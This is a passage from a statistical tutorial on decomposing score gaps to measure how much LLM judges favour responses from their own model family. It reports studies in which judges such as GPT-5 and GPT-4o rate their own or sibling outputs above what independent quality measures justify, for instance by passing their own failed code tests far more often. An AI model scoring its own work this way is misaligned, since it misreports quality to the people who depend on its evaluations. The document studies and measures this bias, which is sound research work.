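| Quality 6.5, 300 words (unrelated mean) | 7.2 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| Quality 7, 400 words (related mean) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Quality 8.5, 500 words | 8.6 | 9.0 | −0.4 |

The judge is lenient toward weak, short responses from its family and strict toward strong, long ones. Related responses are better and longer on average, so they receive less favor than the average unrelated response would if the judge treated it as related. This difference is the interaction of −0.3.

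A developer might use the judge to filter training data, keeping every response that scores at least 6. The weak response in the table would pass if it came from the judge's family and fail if it came from a rival. An analyst who reported only the residual of 0.1 might miss this and conclude that the judge was nearly neutral.

A model with a fixed bonus cannot reveal this pattern. *Play Favorites* compares the judge's ratings with a reference score and adds one constant for the judge's own responses, so its two regression lines are parallel and the estimated favor is the same at every level of quality. A single estimate is easy to report, and using one is reasonable if the favor is constant. An analyst can check whether the favor is constant by fitting separate regressions.

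Opposite errors can cancel in other measures of judge bias too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) studies judges that compare their own response with another model's, and splits their bias into "unearned credit" and "unrecognized merit". Suppose a judge's own response deserves to win 60% of comparisons. If the judge picks its own response in 30% of the comparisons it should lose, it gets unearned credit in 12% of all comparisons. If it also rejects its own response in 20% of the comparisons it should win, its merit goes unrecognized in another 12%. Its net bias is zero, although it chooses wrongly in 24% of comparisons. The paper therefore concentrates on how often a judge picks its own response when it should lose.

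### The steps in order

1. Build the table for one judge and decide which candidates count as related.
2. Choose the attributes and measure them in the same way for both groups.
3. Calculate each group's mean score and mean attributes. The difference between the mean scores is the raw gap.
4. Fit a regression with an intercept to the related rows, then fit one with the same attributes to the unrelated rows.
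5. Put each group's mean attributes into its own equation. If the result is not the group's mean score, there is a mistake in the data or the code.
6. Put the related responses' mean attributes into the unrelated equation to get the counterfactual mean.
7. Subtract the unrelated mean score from the counterfactual mean to get the explained part, and the counterfactual mean from the related mean score to get the residual.
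8. Divide the explained part by attribute, and calculate the interaction to see whether the favor varies between responses.

Jann's oaxaca command for the statistics program Stata does the calculations. The same steps work with a nonlinear or machine-learning model instead of a linear regression, but step 6 then needs the data for each response. As Quintero and colleagues describe, the analyst fits the model on one group, predicts a score for every response in the other group, and averages the predictions. With a linear regression, this gives the same answer as using the means. Steps 6 to 8 of the linear version need only the group means and coefficients, so the owner of a private benchmark could publish those figures and let others check the decomposition without seeing the responses.

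### An accounting identity is not a causal claim

The explained part and the residual always add up to the gap, however badly the attributes are chosen, because the method adds and subtracts the same number. With no attributes, each regression is just an intercept equal to the group's mean score, so the explained part is 0 and the residual is the full 0.8. With quality and length, the explained part is 0.7 and the residual is 0.1. Both pairs add up to 0.8, so the sum cannot be used to judge which set of attributes is better.

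The most similar published calculation is in *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026), which studied essays by American school students. Scores for students from richer and poorer backgrounds differed by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 6. For each group, Kunievsky and Pertusi trained a separate model to predict human graders' scores. To separate content from style, they had a language model rewrite each essay in several styles while keeping its argument. Differences in content accounted for 69% of the gap and differences in style for 26%, both measured with the scoring model for richer students. The other 5% came from differences between the two scoring models and corresponds to a judge's residual.

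Kunievsky and Pertusi call their formula "an accounting identity" and do not treat the 5% as proof of discrimination. Graders may have been biased against poorer students, or those students may have had stricter graders. An analyst who studies one AI judge with a fixed prompt can rule out a difference in graders, since the same judge scores both groups. The residual can still include the effect of any unmeasured difference between the groups.

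The explained part may not be causal either. In the running example, quality accounts for 0.4 points because, among unrelated responses of the same length, those with one more point of quality tend to score 0.8 points higher. But improving a response's quality by one point might not raise its score by 0.8. Better responses might also have clearer formatting, and the judge might be rewarding the formatting. Kunievsky and Pertusi likewise do not treat the estimates from their rewritten essays as causal without further assumptions, such as random assignment of essays to graders.

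Epidemiologists often use a different method, mediation analysis, which assumes a causal order. They add variables to a regression one at a time and see how much the link between group and outcome weakens. If it weakens, they conclude that the group affects the outcome through those variables. *Decomposing mental health inequities* points out that the Oaxaca-Blinder method does not assume a causal order. An analyst can use it without knowing why a model family writes longer responses, but the result does not show that belonging to the family caused the extra length, or that the extra length caused the higher scores.

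The identity also does not show whether either part is fair. If a judge gave half a point to any response that opened with a compliment to the user, and models in its own family did this more often, the resulting advantage would count as explained, because rivals would receive the same half point for the same compliment. The 0.3 points for length in the running example are explained in the same sense, whether or not length is a legitimate reason for a higher score.

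## Choosing the reference valuation

The worked example priced the family's advantages at the unrelated valuation, which is 0.8 points per point of quality and 0.3 points per hundred words. The judge values its own family's responses differently, at 0.6 and 0.1, and the gap can be split just as exactly with those coefficients:

Y_R − Y_U = β_R (X_R − X_U) + [(a_R − a_U) + (β_R − β_U) X_U]

| | Unrelated valuation | Related valuation |
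|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Length | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Explained part | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Explained share of the gap | 87.5% | 50% |

Both columns use the same responses, scores and pair of regressions, but the residual is four times as large in the second. The judge's developer could truthfully report that attributes explain seven-eighths of the gap, and a competitor that they explain half.

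Economists call this the index number problem because it also arises in price indices, where measured inflation depends on whether statisticians use the goods people bought in the first year or the last. For the judge, the two residuals differ by 0.3 points, which is the size of the interaction. The choice would not matter if the judge used the same coefficients for both groups or if the groups had the same mean attributes.

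### The question each valuation answers

The unrelated valuation measures how much the family in the worked example gains from being related, which is 0.1 points.

With the related valuation, the analyst estimates how the rivals' responses would have scored if the judge had treated them like its own family's. They would have averaged 7.2 instead of 6.8, so the rivals lose 0.4 points by being unrelated. Both answers are correct, and they differ because this judge favors its family most on weak, short responses, which the rivals write more often.

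The wage literature has names for these two situations. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) describes David Neumark's 1988 argument that the unexplained gap represents pure nepotism if women's pay is the reference, and pure discrimination if men's pay is the reference. Nepotism here means that employers pay men more than the normal wage, and discrimination means that they pay women less. In the same way, the unrelated valuation treats the judge's favoritism as a bonus for related models, and the related valuation treats it as a penalty for unrelated models.

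The distinction would affect a corrected leaderboard. The family leads its rivals by 0.7 points (7.5 to 6.8) if its bonus is removed, but by only 0.4 points (7.6 to 7.2) if the rivals are judged the same way as the family.

### When the choice reverses the conclusion

In the running example, both valuations give a positive explained part and a positive residual, so they differ only in the sizes of those parts. Quintero and colleagues examined how often the two references give different signs. In their hospital example, an analyst can assign either hospital's patients the risk factors of the other hospital's patients, and the researchers see no general reason to prefer one direction.

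They tested the problem on records of 3,429 intensive-care patients, comparing in-hospital death rates for men and women. The attributes were age, type of unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output. They formed 139 subsets, including age groups, patients with fever and random halves of the data, to imitate the range of samples an analyst might have. They then decomposed the gap in each subset with both references, using five kinds of model. The table shows how many subsets had an explained or unexplained part that changed sign when the reference changed.

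| Model | Subsets with a sign flip (of 139) | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN (a pretrained transformer) | 76 | 19 |

The more flexible models produced more flips, so replacing the linear regression with machine learning would not solve the problem. Quintero and colleagues count a flip as significant if at least one of the two estimates differs significantly from zero, so the other may be indistinguishable from zero.

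In their most detailed case, the sign of the explained part depended on the reference group. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference, the explained part was 2.1 points and clearly above zero, which suggests that men arrived in worse condition. With men as the reference, it was −0.7 points, which suggests that men's condition on arrival gave them a slight advantage or none. Neither this second estimate nor the total gap was significantly different from zero. The sign changed because several measurements, including heart rate, predicted higher mortality among women and lower mortality among men.

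The explained part changes sign when the differences in attributes add up to an advantage at one valuation and a disadvantage at the other. With a single attribute, this requires its coefficient to change sign, but with several it can happen even if every coefficient stays positive. If the family in the running example wrote responses that were half a point better but 150 words shorter than its rivals', the explained part would be 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 at the unrelated valuation and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 at the related one.

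The choice of valuation changes the residual's sign if the judge favors its family at one group's mean attributes and disfavors it at the other's. The running example is close to such a reversal. If the family's responses averaged 500 words instead of 400 and the two equations stayed the same, the residual would be −0.1 at the unrelated valuation and still 0.4 at the related one. An analyst who chose the unrelated valuation would report that the judge is slightly hard on its family, while one who chose the related valuation would report that the judge favors it.

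A larger benchmark does not remove this risk. Quintero and colleagues prove that flips can occur even when the analyst knows every mean and coefficient exactly. In their mathematical model, half of the possible combinations of coefficients flip the explained part. Real data produced far fewer such flips, only 11 of 139 with linear regression. They suggest this is because a factor that raises the risk for men usually raises it for women too. Similarly, a judge will probably reward quality in both groups, but it is less clear that it will treat length or formatting the same way in both.

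Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting results for both references. They found no consensus in published work, and some papers report only one without explaining why. They also acknowledge that their findings could help a researcher choose the more convenient result. A developer evaluating its own judge has an obvious reason to do that, and reporting both results prevents it.

### The case for averaging, and its cost

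Averaging the two valuations avoids choosing between them. Reimers proposed this for wages in 1983. In the running example, averaging gives coefficients of 0.7 for quality and 0.2 for length, with an explained part of 0.55 and a residual of 0.25.

Koh gives a more principled argument for the average. An analyst can get from the unrelated mean of 6.8 to the related mean of 7.6 by changing the attributes and the equation, in either order. If the attributes change first, they add 0.7 points and the equation adds 0.1. If the equation changes first, each adds 0.4. Neither order is better justified, so Koh averages over both. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors whose contributions depend on the order in which they join. For linear regressions, it gives the same answer as Reimers's method.

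Quintero and colleagues object that averaging can hide the disagreement between estimates that it is meant to settle. An average explained part of 0.05 might come from estimates of 0.04 and 0.06, or from estimates of −0.6 and 0.7. The first pair shows that attributes matter little, while the second shows that the answer depends almost entirely on the reference. The average of 0.25 in the running example also measures neither the family's gain nor the rivals' loss.

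Cotton (1988) instead weighted each group's coefficients by its share of the sample. Suppose one-ninth of the responses are related, as when a judge scores its own responses and those of eight unrelated models. The explained part is then 1/9 × 0.4 + 8/9 × 0.7 = 0.667, and the residual is 0.133. Quintero and colleagues doubt that any such weighting is less arbitrary than choosing one of the groups, and they would distrust a conclusion that relied on it.

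### Pooled regressions and the group indicator

Neumark took the reference valuation from a single regression on everyone, with no variable for group membership. For a judge, that would mean fitting one equation to related and unrelated responses together. This method can count favoritism as an effect of the attributes, even though it seems neutral.

Suppose a judge adds one point to every related response and ignores everything else. Half the responses are related. A stock phrase, such as a particular opening, appears in 80% of related responses and 20% of unrelated ones. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% are related, so they receive an average of 0.8 points of favoritism, while those without it receive 0.2. A pooled regression therefore gives the phrase a coefficient of 0.6, although the phrase has no effect on the judge's scores.

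The groups differ by 0.6 in how often they use the phrase, and the phrase's coefficient is also 0.6, so the explained part is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the residual is 0.64. More than a third of a pure bonus is therefore counted as explained. Separate regressions for each group would give the phrase a coefficient of 0 and leave the full one-point bonus in the residual.

Elder, Goddeeris and Haider derived the general result in 2010, and Flachaire and Picard extended it to nonlinear models. If the favor is the same for every response, the pooled residual equals the true favor multiplied by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the attributes predict. In the example, R² is 0.36. The residual shrinks as the attributes predict the family better. Flachaire and Picard illustrate this with hair length, which predicts whether a worker is a woman but does not affect the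 value of the work. Adding it to Neumark's regression would shrink the unexplained pay gap toward zero.

The danger is considerable for AI judges because attributes can reveal a response's author even when they have little to do with its wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. Although the models wrote no text of their own, a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

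The usual remedy is to add a group indicator, a variable that is 1 for related responses and 0 for unrelated ones. The regression can then attribute favoritism to the indicator instead of the phrase. The indicator's coefficient is the residual bias, and the shared coefficients on the attributes are the reference valuation.

However, these shared coefficients still fall between those of the two groups. If the attributes vary and correlate in the same way within each group, each shared coefficient is the average of the two groups' coefficients, weighted by their numbers of responses. With one-ninth of the responses coming from related models, the coefficient for quality is 1/9 × 0.6 + 8/9 × 0.8 = 0.778, and the one for length is 0.278. The explained part is 0.667 and the residual is 0.133, the same as with Cotton's weights.

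The residual can also be calculated from the two original residuals, as 8/9 × 0.1 + 1/9 × 0.4 = 0.133. Słoczyński's *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions* (2020) shows that each group's own residual is weighted by the other group's share. The coefficient for a small group is therefore close to that group's own residual. It differs from the average favor over all responses, which weights each residual by its own group's share and equals 1/9 × 0.1 + 8/9 × 0.4 = 0.367.

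Słoczyński found a similar difference in test scores from about 11,800 American kindergarten children, 19% of them Black and the rest white. After adjustment for family background and other characteristics, the indicator's coefficient for the Black–white gap in mathematics was 0.076 on a standardized scale. The gap averaged 0.051 over the Black children, 0.181 over the white children and 0.157 over all the children, so the coefficient was about half the overall average.

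The table shows the results for the running example, in which one-ninth of the responses come from models related to the judge. The row for the pooled regression without an indicator assumes that quality and length account for 30% of the variation in family membership.

| Reference valuation | Explained part | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Related | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Reimers (equal weights) | 0.550 | 0.250 |
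| Cotton (weights by group share) | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| Pooled, with indicator | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| Pooled, without indicator | 0.707 | 0.093 |

Flachaire and Picard argue that adding the indicator is not always an improvement. When the favor varies between responses, the indicator's coefficient depends most on the kinds of response that both groups produce often, which may be unusual. In one of their invented examples, the two ordinary residuals are 0.214 and 0.134, but the indicator's coefficient is 0.806. Neumark's method gives 0.328 for the same example, so it does not always produce the smallest residual either. They argue that analysts should choose a reference for its meaning and report R² if they use Neumark's. Separate regressions are safer for analyzing a judge because they show both residuals and do not assume that the favor is constant.

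### The choice hidden in studies of judges

Some studies of judges fit a regression with an indicator for the judge's own responses and report its coefficient as the bias. This implicitly sets a reference valuation, though the studies never mention one. *Play Favorites*, for example, fits a single slope for response quality for each judge, regardless of who wrote the response. The judge's own responses are one-ninth of the data, so the slope comes mostly from other models' responses, and the coefficient should usually be close to the residual at the unrelated valuation.

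The hidden reference changes with the number of models in the test. In the running example, the indicator gives 0.133 when the judge's responses are one-ninth of the total. It gives 0.25 when there is only one rival and the judge's responses are half of the total, even if the judge treats every response as before. Two studies of the same judge could report different bias estimates because one tested more rivals.

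Chae and colleagues also used an indicator. Their ten models scored all 300 selections, with the sources hidden, from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The raw gaps ranged from 1.09 points in favor of Kimi K2.6's own selections to 0.90 points against those of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's severity and the general quality of each model's selections, the indicator's coefficient was 0.181 across all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that placed at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two adjacent scores.

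A coefficient of 0.003 suggests that the remaining judges were neutral on average. When the researchers let the favor vary between all ten judges, they also found no significant preference overall, but individual judges still differed substantially, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the quality scored. An analyst studying one particular judge therefore needs separate regressions for that judge.

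### Why the residual does not divide cleanly among attributes

The reference valuation determines the size of the residual, but not how much of it belongs to each attribute. As the worked example showed, a claim that a judge favors its family "through formatting" or "through length" can depend on where a scale has its zero or which category serves as the baseline. *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca and Ransom, 1999) established the baseline-category problem for wages.

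*A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Yun, 2003) gives an example with two groups of workers and three categories, using each category in turn as the omitted baseline. The figures below are contributions to the unexplained part of the gap in log wages.

| | Category 1 left out | Category 2 left out | Category 3 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
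| Categories together | 0.47 | 0.57 | −0.53 |
| Unexplained part | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Differences in how employers reward the categories seem to account for more than the whole unexplained gap when category 1 or 2 is left out, but seem to reduce the gap when category 3 is left out. If the categories were response formats, two analysts who used the same data and reference valuation but left out different categories could disagree about whether a judge's treatment of formatting favors its family or works against it.

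Yun averages the results over every possible choice of omitted category. This requires only one regression for each group. The analyst then subtracts the average of the category coefficients (counting the omitted one as zero) from each coefficient and adds that average to the intercept. In the example, the intercept then contributes 0.10 and the categories 0.17. This makes the result reproducible, but weighting the categories equally is itself a convention. Yun considers and rejects weighting them by how common they are, which would give different figures.

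Numeric attributes have no similar solution. Yun points out that an analyst can measure age from birth, from 18, or from infinitely many other starting points, so there is no complete set to average over. Analysts have to follow the custom in their field, but research on AI judges has no settled custom for where a quality scale should start.

Wang and colleagues interpret the unexplained part of their decomposition of job postings only as a total. To find out whether a judge favors its family more in one format than another, an analyst can use the two equations to predict the favor for a response in each format, holding the other attributes fixed. Those predictions do not depend on which category is omitted.

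### Which valuation to report first

The unrelated valuation is the better one to lead with in a study of favoritism. Its residual measures how many points the family's actual responses gained because of who wrote them, which is what people usually mean by self-preference. It also takes its standard of comparison from responses by models unrelated to the judge.

Using the related valuation as the reference would build the suspected favoritism into the standard. Suppose a judge gives its own family 0.5 points per hundred words and gives rivals nothing for length. If the family's responses are 100 words longer, the related valuation counts 0.5 points as explained by length, although rivals could not have earned those points by writing more. The unrelated valuation leaves those points in the residual. Most benchmarks also contain more unrelated responses than related ones, which makes estimates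 of the unrelated coefficients more precise.

The judge's valuation of attributes in unrelated models' responses is not a standard of what responses deserve, because a judge can overvalue length in everyone's responses. An analyst who wants to weight attributes by how outside raters value them is asking a different question.

The result at the related valuation belongs in the same table or sentence as the main one. For the running example, an analyst could write: "Of the 0.8-point gap, differences in quality and length explain 0.7 points at the unrelated valuation and 0.4 at the related valuation, leaving residuals of 0.1 and 0.4." A reader who saw only the first residual would think the judge was almost neutral, and would not learn that the average rival response would have scored 0.4 points higher if the judge had treated it like one of the family's.

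## Measuring response quality independently of the judge

In the running example, related responses had a mean quality of 7.0 and unrelated ones 6.5. The source of these scores strongly affects the result, because any favoritism in them counts as a difference in quality. An analyst who used the judge's own scores to measure quality would attribute the whole gap to quality and find no residual bias, however biased the judge was.

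A quality score from a sibling model causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the sibling adds half a point to the quality score of every response from its family. The mean quality score of related responses rises to 7.5, while the regression on unrelated responses stays the same. Quality now seems to explain 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 points instead of 0.4, which raises the explained part to 1.1. The residual falls from 0.1 to −0.3, so the analyst would conclude that the judge is biased against its own family.

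The quality score therefore has to come from outside the judge's family. Researchers have used human raters, programs that check answers, and models from other families.

### Human ratings

*Play Favorites* used human ratings. The researchers took 596 prompts from existing collections of questions and summarization tasks, leaving out overly subjective requests such as "Tell me a joke". Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered every prompt, producing 5,364 responses. Three trained raters scored each response on six dimensions: completeness, conciseness, logical robustness (whether the reasoning holds together), logical correctness, helpfulness, and faithfulness to the material in the prompt. The nine models then judged all the responses using the same rubric.

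The regression predicts a judge's score for one response on one dimension:

score = α + a_j + β_j S + γ_j · own + λ_f · sibling + η_d + ε

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Intercept shared by all judges |
| a_j | How generous or severe judge j is toward every response |
| S | Mean of the three human scores for the response on this dimension |
| β_j | Points judge j adds for each point of human score |
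| γ_j | Self-preference: extra points when the response is the judge's own (own = 1) |
| λ_f | Family preference: extra points when the response comes from another model in the judge's family f (sibling = 1) |
| η_d | A constant shift for dimension d |
| ε | The error for this particular score |

Human verdicts could barely change the average favoritism in *Who Judges Matters*. They can change the estimates here because the regression gives each judge a separate bonus, and some judges write better responses than others.

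GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses higher scores than the human ratings predicted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B's was significantly negative. The Claude and GPT judges also favored every other model from their own family in the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both older Claude models. The effects are small in absolute terms, but so are the differences between models, since most mean scores lie between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale that ends at 1. A bonus of about 0.02 could determine whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher.

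Self-favoritism varied by dimension. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored themselves most on logical correctness. Llama 3 8B's negative average came largely from faithfulness, where it marked its own responses down although the human raters saw little difference between models. Most judges also favored themselves more on open-ended questions than on summaries.

The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways:

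- They added response length. Judges gave longer responses higher scores, but this link almost disappeared once the regression included the human ratings, and the estimates of favoritism barely moved.
- They replaced the linear regression with ordered logistic regressions, which treat ratings as ranked categories, and with curves that let a judge's score rise unevenly with the human score. The main conclusions held.
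- They removed the weakest models. Self-preference fell slightly for every judge but remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

All of these versions assume that judges and human raters have the same preferences, apart from the favoritism. If a judge rates a certain style higher than people do, and its own responses have that style, γ_j will include the difference.

### Checkable answers

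A program can check the answers to some questions, so measuring their quality doesn't require raters' opinions. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (from MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own responses with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

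The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one response was correct. When the judge picks its own response, the self-preference is legitimate if that response is correct and harmful if it is incorrect. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge.

| | Mathematics | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks its own response, all pairs | 55.2% | 52.5% | 30.7% |
| Own response correct, when it picks itself | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
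| Picks itself, when only the opponent is correct | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

The last two rows have different denominators, so they do not contradict each other. Suppose a judge's own response is correct in 95 of 100 such pairs and wrong in the other 5, and the judge picks itself in 90 of the 95 and 4 of the 5. Its self-preference is then legitimate in 90 of 94 cases, or 96%, yet it picks itself in 80% of the cases where it should not. Across the eleven judges, the models that solved more problems also preferred themselves more, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82, and most of that preference was legitimate.

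The 86.2% figure deserves some caution because it is an unweighted average over the seven opponents, with 100% against five of them and about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The 100% figures probably rest on very few problems, since a strong model rarely fails a problem that a weak one solves.

A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer for reasons unrelated to authorship. If it believes the answer to a problem is 12, it will prefer "12" whoever wrote it. Harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, as expected if they had simply misunderstood the problem. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

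An analyst can separate favoritism from general error by comparing a judge's mistakes about its own responses with its mistakes about other models' responses. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with rubrics, which break a task into yes-or-no criteria. They used 541 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "no commas", and 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests in total. A program determined which criteria each response met. Twelve models then judged their own and one another's responses, one criterion at a time.

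The researchers calculated how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures, then divided that rate by the corresponding rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38.0%), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models, which gives a ratio of about 20. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.83 for Qwen3 235B.

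Strong models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to notice. The researchers checked how much this mattered by comparing GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still accepted its own failures 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the ratio. GPT-5 may also misread a problem in the same way when it writes code and when it judges that code.

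This large ratio corresponds to a small residual in a decomposition, because the residual depends on how many mistakes there are as well as how differently the judge treats them. GPT-5 failed only 6% of the tests, so its extra leniency of about 36 percentage points toward those failures raises its mean verdict on its own code by 0.06 × 36, or about 2 percentage points.

On IFEval, self-preference was much weaker. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only those for Qwen3 235B (1.30) and Gemma 3 27B (1.08) were significantly so. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it failed only 32 instructions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.48 to 2.53. More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on this benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.56 at low reasoning effort and 1.63 at high effort.

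Self-preference may also shrink when the judge can see the correct answer. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave judges a short reference answer along with each response to a reading-comprehension question. They counted how often a judge accepted its own answer while all six other judges rejected it. Among answers that did not match the reference word for word, the rate was 5.77% for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 0.7% for each of the other three models. But the six other judges included siblings, so the count misses cases where a sibling also favored the answer.

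Analysts can measure the correctness of checkable answers with very little error, but correctness is only part of quality. Two correct proofs can differ in clarity, and a letter of condolence has no correct answer to check against. An analyst can include correctness as one attribute where it applies, but still needs another way to measure the other aspects of quality.

### Other models as gold judges

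Asking models from other families is cheaper than asking people. *Beyond the Surface* uses a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the "gold" judgment. The researchers tested models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families to keep the tested judges separate from the gold ones, though the separation is incomplete for Gemma 2 because Google develops both Gemma and Gemini. They used 500 prompts each from AlpacaEval (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) and a German–English translation set. The DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own responses minus the win rate the gold judges give them.

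In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own responses a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's, while Llama gave Qwen's responses 50.0%. When two judges compare only two candidates, their win rates alone can't show which judge is biased. The gold judges gave Qwen's responses 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points and Llama's is +4.5. By this measure, Qwen slightly underrated its own responses and Llama favored its own.

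Larger models had lower DBG scores. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. The researchers suggest that larger models judge more fairly and accurately, but the score cannot separate fairness from accuracy. A judge that chose at random would give itself a 50% win rate. If its responses deserved to win 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42 even without favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* proposes a baseline for this kind of incompetence.

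Reasoning models also favored themselves a little. A version of Qwen 32B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version and 0.6 for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. These scores and the IFEval results suggest that the benefit of reasoning in mathematics does not extend to every task.

The DBG score depends on the gold judges' own biases being small or canceling out. To check this, the researchers had people compare responses from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to 100 prompts. People preferred the larger model's response 63% of the time, and the gold judges did 66% of the time. People and judges agreed on 74 of the 100 pairs, though chance alone would produce about 54 agreements at those rates. The two models also came from the same family and differed greatly in ability, so the check could hardly have revealed a preference shared by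 the gold judges for one family's style over another's.

Such a taste makes the measurement circular, because the analyst uses it as evidence that the favored responses are better. The harm depends on whether the analyst has measured the favored attribute. Suppose the gold judges in the running example add 0.25 points of quality for every hundred words. The family's lead in quality grows from 0.5 to 0.75, so quality now seems to explain 0.6 points of the gap. But the regression also includes length, whose coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The explained part is still 0.7 and the residual 0.1, so the estimate of favoritism has not changed. However, the analyst has credited some of the reward for length to quality, which matters for deciding whether the gap is fair.

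If the gold judges reward something the analyst has not measured, such as a model family's usual phrasing, the regression cannot compensate in this way. Their preference then raises the explained part of the favoritism and lowers the residual, just as the sibling's half-point bonus did.

Pombal and colleagues measured one form of circularity on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Many of these criteria require judgment, so they used a majority vote of five models from five families as the reference. They then left the tested judge's family out of the vote and recalculated the ratios.

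| Judge | Ratio with its family in the reference | Ratio without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

GPT-oss-120B appeared neutral only because it had a vote in deciding what was correct. Removing its vote raised its ratio and also that of GPT-5, a related model that had no vote.

Leaving out the family does not remove errors that all families share. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria in IFEval and LiveCodeBench that every model had failed, so the correct verdict was always "not met". The judges would agree only by chance if their errors were independent. Agreement among five judges from different families was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the judges were passing some of the same failures.

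*Play Favorites* uses a stricter design for measuring quality with AI judges. It sets aside one model family, takes the mean score from that family's judges as the quality score, and estimates favoritism only among the other families. The results resembled those obtained with human ratings, which makes it less likely that the human raters' peculiarities produced the main findings. Tastes shared by all AI judges could still have affected those findings.

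### Which models the studies tested

Most of these results concern models from 2024 or earlier. The responses and verdicts in *Play Favorites* date from November 2024. *Beyond the Surface* and Chen and colleagues tested models from the same period, plus a few reasoning models from early 2025. Ho and colleagues used open models from 2023 and 2024. The estimates for GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B are weak evidence about the judges that developers use now.

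Researchers have tested newer models, mostly without human ratings. The rubric study by Pombal and colleagues used judges including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studies models that judge text about images, found relatively strong self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and little in GPT-4o. Chae and colleagues tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these judges rated selections of prewritten story ingredients, which have no checkable answer. The newer evidence confirms that self-preference still occurs and varies widely between judges.

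### What noise in the quality score does

Even an unbiased quality score contains random error, because raters misread responses, get tired, or interpret the scale differently. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between responses, so at a reliability of 0.5, half the variation is random error.

Noise in the quality score barely changes a group's mean, because errors in both directions cancel over many responses. But it weakens the correlation between the quality score and the judge's score, so the regression underestimates how much the judge rewards quality. If quality is unrelated to length within each group, the quality coefficient is multiplied by the quality score's reliability. In the running example, it halves from 0.8 to 0.4.

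| | Quality measured exactly | Reliability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for quality | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Explained by quality | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Explained by length | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The judge and the responses are the same in both columns, but the residual has tripled. At the related valuation it rises from 0.4 to 0.55. In general, noise adds this amount to the residual:

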